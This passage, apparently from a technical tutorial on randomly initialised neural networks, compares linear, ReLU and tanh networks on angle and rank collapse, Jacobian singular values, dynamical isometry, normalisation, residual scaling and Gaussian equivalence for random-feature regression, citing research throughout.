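5. Repeat the linear runs with layers of width 40, a weight variance of one over the number of inputs to each layer, and the squared length multiplied by 100/40 to bring its mean back to 1. The histogram should now nearly match that of the ReLU networks.
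6. Reduce the width of the ReLU layers to 4, with a weight variance of two over the number of inputs to each layer, and count exact zeros before you take any logarithms. About 72 per cent of the networks should give zero. The same test on linear networks should give none, unless the numbers become too small for the computer to represent.
7. Replace ReLU with tanh at width 100, using a weight variance of 1/100. Run it once with an input of length 10, so that K starts at 1, and once with an input of length 0.1. Divide each squared length by the mean over all the networks at that layer. The variance of this ratio at layer 20 should be roughly 0.13 for the large input and close to the linear network's value for the small one (about 0.4 by the first-order formula, or 0.49 exactly).

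## Comparing random networks on many inputs: angles and rank

With random weights, an absolute value network and a linear network have exactly the same distribution of signal sizes on any single input, but they differ on pairs of inputs after one layer. If two inputs are perpendicular, a wide linear layer keeps the cosine of the angle between their representations near 0. A wide absolute value layer raises it to 0.64, and a wide ReLU layer raises it to 0.32. Comparing signal sizes on one input cannot reveal this difference, because the size of a signal does not determine its direction, and a network needs different directions to tell inputs apart.

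### What one layer does to an angle

Suppose two inputs of length 1 are separated by an angle θ, and a unit's weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Its values on these inputs depend only on the part of its weight vector that lies in the plane containing them. That part points at a random angle φ from the first input, and its squared length r² averages 2. The unit therefore computes r cos φ on the first input and r cos(φ − θ) on the second.

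In a linear layer, the product of these two values, averaged over all directions, is cos θ. A wide layer has enough units to come close to this average, so it nearly preserves the angle. Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, trace this to a classical lemma about random projections. If the width exceeds a constant times log(1/δ)/ε², the cosine changes by less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the dimension of the inputs.

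With ReLU, a unit contributes to the product only if it is active on both inputs, which requires φ to lie between θ − π/2 and π/2. Averaging over this arc, and doubling the result because ReLU networks use twice the weight variance, gives the new angle θ′:

cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

For perpendicular inputs, a quarter of the units are active on both, and all their products are positive. A linear layer has equally many positive and negative products, which cancel. Applying the map repeatedly to perpendicular inputs gives these values for a very wide network:

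| Layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, cosine | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ReLU, angle | 90° | 71° | 60° | 53° | 29° | 18° |
| Linear, angle | 90° | 90° | 90° | 90° | 90° | 90° |

The same calculation works for any activation function with slope a above zero and slope b below it:

cos θ′ = cos θ + k (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π, with k = (a − b)²/(a² + b²)

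The factor k is 0 for a linear network, 0.8 for leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 below zero, 1 for ReLU and 2 for the absolute value. It depends on the difference between the activation's slopes above and below zero, so it measures the kink at zero, which a test on one input can miss.

Tanh has no kink at zero, and because it is an odd function, reversing one input reverses the sign of the cosine. Perpendicular inputs therefore stay perpendicular on average, as in a linear network.

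The ReLU map assumes fully connected layers. Nachum and colleagues passed pairs of images from Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet through one random convolutional ReLU layer with 100 filters, and the cosine between the two images hardly changed. A convolutional layer applies the map to each small patch separately, and natural images contain large areas of nearly uniform colour. In two black-and-white images, for example, corresponding patches are usually both white, or at least one is black. Two white patches have a cosine of 1, which the map doesn't change, and a pair with a black patch adds nothing to the dot product. When the inputs were correlated Gaussian noise instead of images, the convolutional layer shrank angles as a fully connected one does.

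### How fast the angle shrinks

For small angles, sin θ − θ cos θ is about θ³/3, so each very wide ReLU layer reduces θ by about θ²/(3π). The quantity 1/θ therefore grows by 1/(3π) per layer, and after ℓ layers the angle approaches

θ ≈ 3π/ℓ

whatever it was at the start. The approximation needs many layers to become accurate. After 100 layers it gives 5.4 degrees, and the exact map, starting from perpendicular inputs, gives just under 5.

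A linear network has no such term, but its angles still shrink if its width is finite. Split the second input into a part along the first input and a part perpendicular to it. A random layer sends the perpendicular part in a random direction, and on average 1/n of its squared length ends up along the first input's new representation. The average of ln sin²θ therefore falls by about 1/n per layer, so a typical sine falls as

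sin θ ∝ exp(−ℓ/2n)

With 20 layers of width 100, this shrinks a small angle by about 10 per cent. In a linear network, though, inputs that start perpendicular are as likely to approach opposite directions as the same direction, so their average cosine stays at zero at every depth. The typical size of the cosine still grows roughly as √(ℓ/n) until it nears 1, so measuring the collapse requires averaging the squared cosine.

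ReLU networks have a finite-width term too. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, found that for small angles and large widths, each layer changes the angle according to

ln sin²θ′ ≈ ln sin²θ − 2θ/(3π) − 2/n

The last term is twice the corresponding term for a linear network, because two inputs at a small angle activate almost the same half of the units, so ReLU acts on them like a linear layer of width n/2. The two effects that shrink the angle are equally strong when θ = 3π/n. In a network of width 100, this angle is 5.4 degrees, and inputs that start perpendicular reach it after roughly 60 layers. Beyond that depth the angle falls exponentially, and the 3π/ℓ law overestimates it. At 100 layers the typical angle is a little under 3 degrees, while the law predicts nearly 5.

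Jakub and Nica checked their theory on 5,000 random networks of width 256, with inputs that started 0.1 radians apart. After 30 layers, a statistical test could not distinguish the measured distribution of angles from the predicted one. The variance of ln sin²θ across networks grows by about 8/n per layer, whereas infinite-width theory predicts no variation between networks. In this experiment, this growth makes the angle vary by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction in a typical network.

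Li, Nica and Roy (2022), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, found the same faster collapse in ReLU networks with 150 layers of width 150. They attribute this to random fluctuations shrinking as the cosine between two representations approaches 1. A fluctuation can push the representations close together, but later ones are then too small to separate them again.

They also worked out how to stop the kink from dominating. If the slope below zero is 1 − 1/√n, the factor k is about 1/(2n), so the activation function and the finite width have effects of similar size in each layer. These networks have a non-trivial limit as depth and width grow in proportion. If the slope approaches 1 more quickly, the limit is a linear network, and if it approaches 1 more slowly, all inputs collapse together.

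### From angles to rank

With many inputs, the Gram matrix contains all the lengths and angles of the representations. Rank collapse means the representations become nearly parallel, so one eigenvalue of this matrix dominates. A convenient measure of this is the participation ratio, the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals m for m perpendicular representations of equal length, and 1 if they are all parallel.

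In a very wide ReLU network, m perpendicular inputs of equal length all end up with the same cosine c between them, so the ratio is m/(1 + (m − 1)c²). In a linear network, each squared cosine is about ℓ/n while the depth is well below the width. The lengths also vary a little, and together these effects give a ratio of about m/(1 + mℓ/n). For 100 inputs this gives:

| Participation ratio after | 1 layer | 3 layers | 20 layers |
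|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, infinite width | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear, width 1,000 | 91 | 77 | 33 |
| Linear, width 100 | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| ReLU, infinite width | 9 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

Both networks lose rank with depth. The linear network does so because many small random overlaps add up, and widening the layers prevents this if the number of inputs stays the same. Widening doesn't help the ReLU network, which loses rank because every layer moves every pair of inputs closer together.

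The singular values of the product of the weights explain the linear loss in more detail. In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) derived the exponential rate at which each singular value grows or shrinks with depth in a product of random matrices, with or without random masks. By their formula, the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest grows exponentially, at a rate of about 1/(2n) per layer without masks and 1/n with half the units masked. These are the finite-width rates at which angles shrink in the linear and ReLU networks, respectively.

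This description holds only for very deep networks. *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products* (2020) proves that the growth rates of the largest singular values are nearly independent and Gaussian once the depth exceeds the width by certain logarithmic factors.

In the formula of Haas and colleagues without masks, by contrast, the gap between the largest and middle singular values grows on a log scale by about ½ ln 2, or 0.35, per layer at any large width, so the middle one shrinks by a factor of about 1.4 per layer relative to the largest. An infinitely wide linear network can therefore preserve the angle between any two given inputs even though its weight matrix, which has as many directions as units, stretches some directions increasingly more than others as layers are added.

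### Sampling networks before training

Huh and colleagues (2023), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, measured the loss of rank directly. They sampled 4,096 sets of random weights for networks with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers and input, hidden and output dimensions of 32. They passed 256 random inputs through each network and computed the effective rank of the matrix of cosines between the representations. They defined effective rank as the entropy of the normalised singular values, without taking its exponential. For both linear and ReLU networks, with either normal or uniform weights, the distribution of effective ranks shifted lower as depth increased.

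The linear and ReLU networks agree in this experiment, but it can't show whether their results have the same cause. At width 32, the finite-width effect alone is large. The calculation used for the table above predicts that a linear network's participation ratio falls from about 15 after one layer to about 2 after sixteen. Repeating the experiment with a fixed number of inputs and much wider layers would separate the two explanations, because the linear networks should then keep most of their rank.

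Huh and colleagues also proved that, in the limit of infinitely large weight matrices, adding a layer to a linear network never increases the effective rank of the matrices' product if all the weights come from the same normal distribution. This product determines the Gram matrix, and extra layers only change how likely each linear map is under random sampling. They write that for nonlinear models "we cannot make the same claims".

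The inputs x and −x show why the argument stops there. They lie on one line, so together they have rank 1, and a linear network keeps them at rank 1. A ReLU layer maps them to vectors with no active units in common, which are perpendicular and have rank 2. A single ReLU layer can therefore increase the rank, even though many successive ReLU layers bring the representations closer together. The shape of the weight matrices alone doesn't determine the rank, because different inputs use different masks.

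### Batch normalisation

Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2020), in *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks*, used linear networks to study a common remedy. Batch normalisation rescales each hidden unit so that its values have the same average size across a batch of inputs. (The standard version also subtracts the unit's mean, which they left out of the analysis and found made no difference in their settings.)

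Without normalisation, the representations in a random linear network converge to rank 1 as depth grows. Daneshmand and colleagues proved that with normalisation, the number of singular values above a fixed threshold stays at least of order √n on average at any depth. The proof requires full-rank inputs, standard random weights, and residual connections with a small enough weight on each layer's own output. In simulations with a million layers and widths from 8 to 256, the √n pattern also held for larger weights on the layer outputs and for networks without residual connections.

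Normalisation works here because the dominant direction is stronger in some units than in others. In a unit with little of it, rescaling amplifies whatever else the unit carries. In the simulations this separated nearly parallel inputs, but exactly parallel inputs stay parallel because rescaling can't create differences that don't exist. Full whitening would make all the directions equally strong, but it would take much more computation.

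The proof doesn't cover ReLU networks, so the evidence for them is experimental. At width 32, the rank dropped in the early layers of both normalised and unnormalised ReLU networks, but with normalisation it then stayed above √32, or about 5.7. On Fashion-MNIST, unnormalised ReLU networks of width 128 had lost their rank before training, and those with more than about ten layers learned almost nothing. Normalised networks still trained well with 32 layers.

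This correlation could have another cause, so Daneshmand and colleagues also changed the rank deliberately. Training got worse when they chose starting weights that undermined batch normalisation's rank-preserving effect, and deep unnormalised networks could train after a preliminary phase that raised the rank. In this case, the linear theory identified a property that also mattered in ReLU networks, although it does not describe how ReLU itself reduces the rank.

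### Residual connections and the activation's mean

A residual connection on its own doesn't prevent rank collapse. Daneshmand and colleagues proved that a linear network with layers of the form I + γW, where W has Gaussian entries and γ is fixed between 0 and 1, still converges to rank 1 after rescaling. Preventing the collapse requires γ to shrink as the network gets deeper.

*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) measured the effective rank of the input-output Jacobian in residual ReLU networks to find how quickly the residual branch has to shrink as depth grows. In a linear network, this Jacobian is the product of the layers. At initialisation, the effective rank depended on the size of the residual branch times √L, where L is the number of blocks, so scaling the branch by 1/√L kept the rank constant. This is because the blocks' contributions point in nearly independent directions, so their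 sum grows only as √L relative to the direct path.

The rank also depends on where the network normalises. If it normalises the input of each branch, the main signal grows from block to block, so later branches change it relatively less and the rank levels off. If it instead rescales the main signal after each addition, the branches keep their relative size and the rank collapses.

ReLU networks can also lose the rank of their representations in a way that linear ones can't. Everett studied networks in which each block normalises its input, multiplies it by one random matrix, applies ReLU and adds the result to the main signal. The effective rank (here the exponential of the entropy) fell at every width tested:

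| Effective rank as a share of width | Layer 32 | Layer 128 | Layer 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 128 | 22% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Width 256 | 23% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Width 512 | 25% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| Width 1,024 | 30% | 4.7% | 0.6% |

The cause is the activation function's nonzero mean. ReLU never gives a negative output, so every block adds a vector with a positive component along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, ..., 1), whatever the block's weights are. These components add up in proportion to the number of blocks, while the parts that depend on the random weights partly cancel and grow only as the square root of that number. With enough blocks, the all-ones direction dominates the representation of every input.

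The share of each block's average output that points in this direction, measured by squared length, is the square of the activation's mean divided by the mean of its square. For a Gaussian input, this ratio is 1/π, or about 0.32, for ReLU, 0.64 for the absolute value, 0.19 for GELU, 0.12 for SiLU (another smooth relative of ReLU) and 0 for tanh. One ReLU layer also produces a cosine of 1/π from two perpendicular inputs, because a unit's values on those inputs are independent and so their product averages to the square of the mean. Everett measured a cosine of 0.320 between the average outputs of different ReLU blocks, close to the predicted 1/π.

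A centred activation such as tanh prevents a single direction from dominating the representations. In networks of width 256 with 512 blocks, the strongest direction accounted for 8 per cent of the representations' squared length with tanh and essentially all of it with ReLU.

Adding a second random matrix after the ReLU also works. It turns the all-ones direction into a different random direction in each block, so the blocks' averages no longer line up, and their sum grows roughly as the square root of the number of blocks. The strongest direction then held 70 per cent of the squared length, but the rest was spread so widely that the effective rank stayed near half the width. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, also have a second matrix after the nonlinearity in their feedforward blocks.

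Subtracting the mean before the branch only slows the collapse, because ReLU creates a new mean afterwards. After 512 blocks of width 256, the effective rank was 8 per cent of the width with this subtraction and 1 per cent without it. Subtracting the mean after the ReLU, before adding the result to the main signal, kept the effective rank at about 75 per cent of the width. Rescaling at that point without subtracting the mean made no difference.

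Low rank at initialisation doesn't always prevent learning. On CIFAR-10, Everett's normalised one-matrix networks reached nearly the same accuracy as two-matrix networks at every depth up to 1,000, although their representations started with an effective rank of about 2. This limits what Daneshmand and colleagues' results imply for residual networks. However, CIFAR-10 is an easy task, and Everett leaves open whether low initial rank is harmful on harder ones.

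### Finding the cause in a given network

If a random ReLU network and a random linear network both have low rank, two tests can help separate the causes. The first is to widen the layers while keeping the inputs fixed, which should reduce the loss of rank due to finite width but not the loss due to the activation function. The second is to subtract the average representation over all the inputs and measure the rank again. In a very wide ReLU network with 100 perpendicular inputs of equal length, this raises the participation ratio to 99 at any depth, because the inputs differ equally in all the remaining directions. In a linear network it changes little, since the inputs have no systematic shared direction. Real inputs start at different angles from one another, so subtracting the average will usually recover only part of the rank.

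## Comparing how random networks pass gradients back

An error at the output must pass back through the later layers before it can change the early ones. Backpropagating it all the way to the input multiplies it by the transpose of the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. In a linear network, the Jacobian is the product of the weight matrices, so it is the same for every input. Its singular values are the factors by which errors in different directions grow or shrink on the way back.

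The usual scaling rules for random weights set the average squared singular value to 1. A random error then keeps its squared length on average, but individual singular values can be far from 1.

### Products of random matrices

Suppose a two-unit layer has a matrix with rows (1, ±0.8) and (0, 0.6), where a coin flip decides the sign. Averaged over the two signs, this layer exactly preserves the squared length of every vector, as does any stack of such layers with independent signs. But multiplying ten of these matrices with alternating signs, starting with plus, gives a matrix with rows (1, 0.50) and (0, 0.006). Its singular values are 1.12 and 0.005, so an error passed back along the weaker singular direction ends up about 200 times smaller than an equal error along the stronger one. Other sign choices change only the top right entry, and the smaller singular value never exceeds about 0.006.

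If every layer is a rotation instead, the product is also a rotation, so both its singular values are 1 at any depth. The same holds in any number of dimensions for orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect without stretching.

Gaussian matrices behave like the first example. Saxe and colleagues multiplied 1,000-by-1,000 Gaussian matrices and found that, as they added layers, most singular values became vanishingly small while a long tail of very large ones remained. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) gives exact values for infinite width. The squared singular values of a product of L Gaussian matrices have mean 1 and variance L, and the largest squared value is (L + 1)^(L+1)/L^L, or about 2.7L. With 100 layers, the largest singular value is therefore 16.5.

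Saxe and colleagues introduced the term dynamical isometry for the stronger condition that as many singular values as possible are close to 1. Random orthogonal weights satisfy it exactly in a linear network.

### How wide a linear network has to be

The difference affects training time. In the MNIST experiments of Saxe and colleagues, deeper networks took longer to learn when they started from independent random weights, but learning time did not grow with depth when they started from random orthogonal weights. The gap was modest at around six layers, a typical depth for large applications at the time, and widened in deeper networks.

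Greedy pretraining, a third way to initialise the network, gave the same learning times as orthogonal weights. Each layer first learns to reproduce the output of the layer below, after which the product of a linear network's weight matrices is close to the identity. Pretraining prepares the network for the real task only if the main axes of the inputs match the input directions of the task's modes, as they roughly do in MNIST.

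Proofs followed several years later. Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, showed that gradient descent from Gaussian weights reaches the global minimum if the network is wide enough for its depth. Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, then removed the dependence on depth for orthogonal weights. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the target map, these widths are sufficient:

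Gaussian: n ≥ L r κ³ d
orthogonal: n ≥ r κ² d, and n at least the number of inputs

Here r is the rank of the input data, d is the number of outputs, and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the inputs' Gram matrix. In both cases the number of steps grows in proportion to κ, as it does when you fit a single matrix by gradient descent.

The factor L in the Gaussian condition is nearly unavoidable. Hu and colleagues proved that if every layer's width is at most of order L^(1−γ), for some positive γ, the loss very probably stays between 0.4 and 0.6 times the sum of the squared targets for a number of steps exponential in L^γ. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5 times that sum, so the trained network has learned almost nothing in those steps.

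In a random network, the typical signal can shrink with depth even though its average doesn't, as the log-normal law describes. The gradient for any one layer contains the product of all the other layers. In a deep, narrow network, this product includes a long run of layers that shrinks every vector exponentially, so the weights hardly move.

Hu and colleagues also trained networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths up to 700 on synthetic data. The width needed for training grew linearly with depth for Gaussian weights and was roughly constant for orthogonal weights. All these widths were below the input dimension of 1,024. The theorem for orthogonal weights doesn't cover networks this narrow, so the advantage of orthogonal weights seems to extend beyond the proven cases.

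However, the theorem describes training that is close to lazy. Its proof shows that the map computed by any run of consecutive layers, short of the whole network, changes by at most 10 per cent. This training lacks the stage-by-stage learning of modes that occurs when the initial weights are small.

### What the activation function adds

In a nonlinear network the Jacobian at a given input is

J = D_L W_L ... D_1 W_1

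where each D is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of the activation function at every unit. (This version applies the activation function after the last layer too.) Pennington and colleagues calculated its singular values with free probability, a theory of large random matrices whose directions are unrelated to one another.

Their formulas imply that, for wide networks, the relative variance (the variance divided by the square of the mean) of the Jacobian's squared singular values is a sum over layers. Each layer contributes the relative variance of its weight matrix's squared singular values, which is 1 for Gaussian weights and 0 for orthogonal ones, plus the relative variance of its squared slopes.

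With ReLU, half the slopes are 1 and half are 0. Their squares have mean ½ and variance ¼, so the relative variance is 1. ReLU therefore spreads the singular values as much as a Gaussian weight matrix does. For 100 very wide layers, with the weights scaled to keep the mean square at 1:

| | Variance of squared singular values | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, orthogonal | 0 | 1 |
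| Linear, Gaussian | 100 | 16.5 |
| ReLU, orthogonal | 100 | 16.4 |
| ReLU, Gaussian | 200 | 23.3 |

Orthogonal weights fail here because of the deleted units. After one orthogonal ReLU layer, half the squared singular values are 0, because half the outputs no longer respond to the input. The other half are 2, because the weights have to be larger to keep the average at 1. The next layer rotates the surviving directions at random and deletes half the units again. Some surviving directions lie mostly in the deleted units and others mostly in the active ones, so after two layers the non-zero squared singular values lie between 0 and 4. Further layers repeat this, and rescaling the weights cannot restore directions that have been multiplied by zero.

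Leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 below zero is hardly better, since it adds 0.96 per layer.

This calculation treats the slopes as independent of the weights, although the weights help determine them. For ReLU on one input, Hanin and Nica's sign-flipping argument justifies this treatment at any width. Pastur (2020), in *On Random Matrices Arising in Deep Neural Networks*, proved it valid for Gaussian weights in the large-width limit when the activation function has bounded values and slopes, which includes tanh but not ReLU.

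### Why tanh can keep the spectrum together

Saxe and colleagues computed the Jacobian of a tanh network with 100 layers of 1,000 units, using random orthogonal weights multiplied by a gain g. At g = 1, a substantial fraction of the singular values stayed of order one, even when the inputs were large enough to saturate tanh. The singular values became extremely small when g was below 1. A gain of 0.9, for example, multiplies an error by about 0.00003 over 100 layers, even if tanh has a slope of 1 at every unit. The singular values spread out when g was above 1, but at g = 1.1 the spread was still mild compared with that of a Gaussian linear network.

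The rule for adding variances explains the result at g = 1. For a small value h, the squared slope of tanh is about 1 − 2h². If K is the average of h², the squared slopes have a relative variance of about 8K². At this gain K falls to about 1/(2ℓ) at layer ℓ, so layer ℓ adds about 2/ℓ² to the total. Layers 11 to 100 together add 0.17, compared with 90 in a ReLU network. Between layers 10 and 100, the singular values all shrink by a similar factor of about three.

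Pennington and colleagues analysed hard tanh, which has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope 0 outside. Like ReLU, it blocks the gradient at some units, but the fraction of units affected depends on the size of the signal. To keep the singular values close together over L layers, this fraction must be at most about 1/L. With 100 layers, that is one unit in a hundred, which requires K to be about 0.15 or less. Shrinking the signal doesn't help with ReLU, which blocks the gradient at half the units however small the signal is.

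Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli later found in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks* (2018) that, for a variety of activation functions, the singular values can stay concentrated around one even as depth goes to infinity.

In these cases the linear model is a good guide to the nonlinear network because the network is almost linear at initialisation. But a network can have dynamical isometry without being nearly linear. The absolute value function has slopes of 1 and −1, which both square to 1, so an absolute value network with orthogonal weights has perfect dynamical isometry at any depth and width. The Jacobian describes only small changes around one input, so it can't show how such a network changes the angle between two distant inputs.

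### Does isometry speed up nonlinear training?

Pennington and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of width 400 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. They compared ReLU networks, tanh networks that started nearly linear, and tanh networks that started with larger signals, each with Gaussian and with orthogonal weights. The average squared singular value started at 1 in every network, so the singular values differed only in their spread.

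Orthogonal weights gave a clear advantage in the nearly linear tanh networks and little advantage in the other two, as the theory predicts. The gap between tanh and ReLU networks was larger, and the nearly linear orthogonal tanh networks learned several orders of magnitude faster than the slowest ReLU networks. But that comparison is less informative, because tanh and ReLU differ in other ways too. The ordering was the same with all four optimisers tested.

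Orthogonal tanh networks matched linear networks only partly, because their training time grew as the square root of depth instead of staying constant. Isometry lasted longest during training, and training speed and test accuracy peaked, when the signals started at a small but non-zero size, not when the network started out most linear.

Hu and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain such successes in very deep nonlinear networks. They cite, for example, Xiao and others (2018), who trained plain tanh convolutional networks with 10,000 layers by choosing starting weights that give dynamical isometry.

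A ReLU network can also start with isometry, but only if its weights are not independent. Suppose the hidden units come in pairs with opposite incoming weights, and the next layer subtracts one unit of each pair from the other. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the subtraction recovers z and the network starts out exactly linear. This requires two hidden units for each value the network passes forward. Training soon breaks the pairing, since only one unit of each pair is active on a given input.

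In *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry* (2018), Burkholz and Dubatovka proposed a simple initialisation scheme for ReLU layers that guarantees perfect dynamical isometry. It consistently beat He initialisation in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Residual connections and normalisation

Special starting weights matter less in networks with residual connections and normalisation. A residual block has the Jacobian I + γB, where I comes from the direct path, B is the Jacobian of the random branch, and γ scales that branch. If B has a mean squared singular value of 1, each block adds only about 2γ² to the relative variance. In a network of L blocks with γ = 1/√L, the total is about 2 at any depth. This holds even if the branch contains a ReLU, because the direct path carries errors past the units that the ReLU sets to zero. This agrees with Everett's finding that the same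 scaling keeps the effective rank of the Jacobian constant.

Orvieto, Kohler and colleagues (2021) found in *Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods* that, without such help, gradients typically vanish in linear and ReLU networks that are deeper than they are wide, even with the standard scaling. Their simplest example is a chain of single weights drawn uniformly between −√3 and √3. The square of the product averages 1 at any depth, but with 50 weights its typical size is about 10^(−10).

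The curvature of the loss vanishes too, so training starts on a flat plateau near a saddle. Orvieto and colleagues found that RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, trained the chain in a number of steps that didn't depend on depth. They argue that the combination of batch normalisation and residual connections lets nonlinear networks avoid the plateau.

They also describe orthogonal initialisation as restricted to linear networks. This is fair for ReLU, the only nonlinear activation they analyse, but too strong for tanh, given the CIFAR-10 results. Orthogonal weights remain useful for tanh networks without residual connections or normalisation.

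### When the details of the weights don't matter

The results so far are for Gaussian or orthogonal weights. Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that many other random weights give a masked Jacobian with the same largest singular value as Gaussian ones. They fix the depth, let the width go to infinity, and assume that the masks are independent fair coin flips, unrelated to the weights. Every weight must have mean zero and variance 2/n. The weights must also meet one of two further conditions:

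- They are independent, and the largest of them shrinks fast enough as the network widens.
- They are Gaussian, and the correlation between any two in the same layer is much smaller than n^(−3/2)/log n.

The result applies to pruning, which removes weights to reduce the compute a network needs to run. If you delete a random fraction p of the weights before training, you have to multiply the rest by 1/√(1 − p) to restore the variance. Without this correction, deleting half the weights in a 20-layer network makes the largest singular value about 1,000 times smaller. Deleting the smallest weights requires a different factor, because the remaining weights are larger than average. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 on Fashion-MNIST, Dadoun and colleagues found that the correction made randomly pruned networks much easier to train.

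The theorem concerns only the largest singular value, so it doesn't establish that the rest of the spectrum matches. It also doesn't cover orthogonal weights, whose entries are uncorrelated but neither independent nor jointly Gaussian. In the 100-layer ReLU networks above, the largest singular value is 16.4 with orthogonal weights and 23.3 with Gaussian ones.

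## Replacing a random nonlinear layer with a linear one plus noise

The simplest way to train a random network is to keep the hidden layer fixed and fit only the output weights, which is linear regression on the hidden units' values. If the input dimension d, the width n and the number of training examples m are all large and of similar size, and some further conditions hold, the test error is the same as if the hidden layer were linear, with a constant and independent noise added to each unit. Researchers call this result Gaussian equivalence.

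### Splitting an activation function into three parts

Let z be a unit's value before the activation function φ, and suppose z is a standard Gaussian. Write

φ(z) = μ_0 + μ_1 z + r(z)

where μ_0 is the average of φ(z) and μ_1 is the average of zφ(z), which is the slope of the best straight-line fit. The remainder r(z) then averages zero and is uncorrelated with z. If μ_*² is the average of r(z)², the mean squares add up:

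average of φ(z)² = μ_0² + μ_1² + μ_*²

For ReLU, only positive values of z contribute, so the average of φ(z)² is ½ and the average of zφ(z) is also ½. The average of φ(z) is 1/√(2π), or 0.399. The remainder therefore has a mean square of 0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25 = 0.091. The same calculation for two other functions gives:

| | ReLU | Tanh | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total mean square | 0.500 | 0.394 | 1 |
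| Constant part, μ_0² | 0.159 | 0 | 0.637 |
| Linear part, μ_1² | 0.250 | 0.367 | 0 |
| Remainder, μ_*² | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.363 |
| Remainder as a share of the total | 18% | 7% | 36% |

The linear part is 2.8 times the remainder for ReLU and 13 times for tanh. The ReLU ratio is the same at any signal size. For tanh, the remainder's share is roughly (2/3)K² when z has a small mean square K. In a critical tanh network, K is about 0.025 after 20 layers, so the remainder's share is below 0.05 per cent.

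The absolute value has no linear part, so no choice of output weights can extract a linear function of x from a hidden layer of absolute values.

### Why the remainder acts like noise

The remainder is deterministic, since the same input always produces the same r(z). It resembles noise only when many units and inputs are taken together.

Two random weight vectors in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine c of typical size 1/√d. The linear parts of the two units with these weights have correlation c, but if the units are ReLUs, their remainders have a correlation of only about 0.88c². With d = 1,000, these correlations are typically about 0.03 and 0.001 in size.

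Even tiny correlations can matter when there are very many of them. Random correlations of size ε among n units change the eigenvalues of the units' covariance matrix by an amount of order ε√n. For the linear parts this is √(n/d), which stays fixed as n and d grow in proportion, so the equivalent model has to keep these correlations. For the remainders it is √n/d, which goes to zero. (The average of c² is not zero, but this adds only a component shared by all the units, which the constant term absorbs.) The equivalent hidden unit is therefore

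h_i = μ_0 + μ_1 (w_i·x) + μ_* ξ_i

where w_i is the unit's weight vector and ξ_i is a fresh standard Gaussian for every unit and every example.

This argument works only if the weight vectors are random and nearly perpendicular and the sizes grow in proportion. The inputs must also vary in many directions, or z would not be close to Gaussian for most units.

### Proofs for one layer

Pennington and Worah (2017) used a similar idea in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning* to study the spectrum of matrices built from a random nonlinear layer. The prediction error depends on both this spectrum and how the target lines up with it. In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2019) calculated this error for ridge regression with inputs and weight vectors distributed uniformly over a sphere. Their theorem covers ReLU, and their formula depends on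 the activation function only through the ratio of μ_1 to μ_*, provided the ridge penalty is measured in units of μ_*². They then simulated the noisy linear model with ReLU's constants, d = 100 and m = 300, and its test error closely followed the formula for the ReLU network.

In *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, Hu and Lu (2020) extended the equivalence to other convex losses, such as the logistic loss used in classification. They replace the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones, one training example at a time, and bound the total effect. The proof requires Gaussian inputs and weights and a smooth, odd activation function, so it covers tanh but not ReLU. But in their simulations with d = 200 and m = 600, a ReLU layer and its noisy linear counterpart already had nearly equal training and test errors. *Universality of max-margin classifiers* (2023) extends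 the result to classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

All of these results concern errors averaged over inputs. On any particular input, the two models generally make different predictions.

### What the noise changes

The noise makes the equivalent model behave differently from a plain linear network. With input dimension d = 100, m = 300 training examples and n = 400 hidden units, the values of the linear units vary in only 100 directions, so no output weights can fit 300 noisy targets exactly. ReLU units vary in 400 directions and can fit them all, as can the equivalent model, because its independent noise supplies the extra directions.

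This also changes the test error. With a small penalty, the error of a random ReLU layer shows double descent: it rises to a peak as the width approaches the number of examples, where the network can just fit all of them, and then falls again. The noisy linear model also peaks at n = m, but a linear layer without noise does not when m is larger than d.

The extra directions do not help the network learn a nonlinear target, however. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) combines earlier results to show that ridge regression on a fixed random layer cannot beat the best linear predictor on the raw inputs in this regime. Suppose the target is ReLU(β·x), where β has length 1 and x is Gaussian. The target's variance is 0.341, of which the linear part contributes 0.25 and the nonlinear part 0.091. The nonlinear part also acts as noise, so the error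 is at least 0.091, or 27 per cent of the variance, whatever the width-to-dimension ratio.

### Several layers

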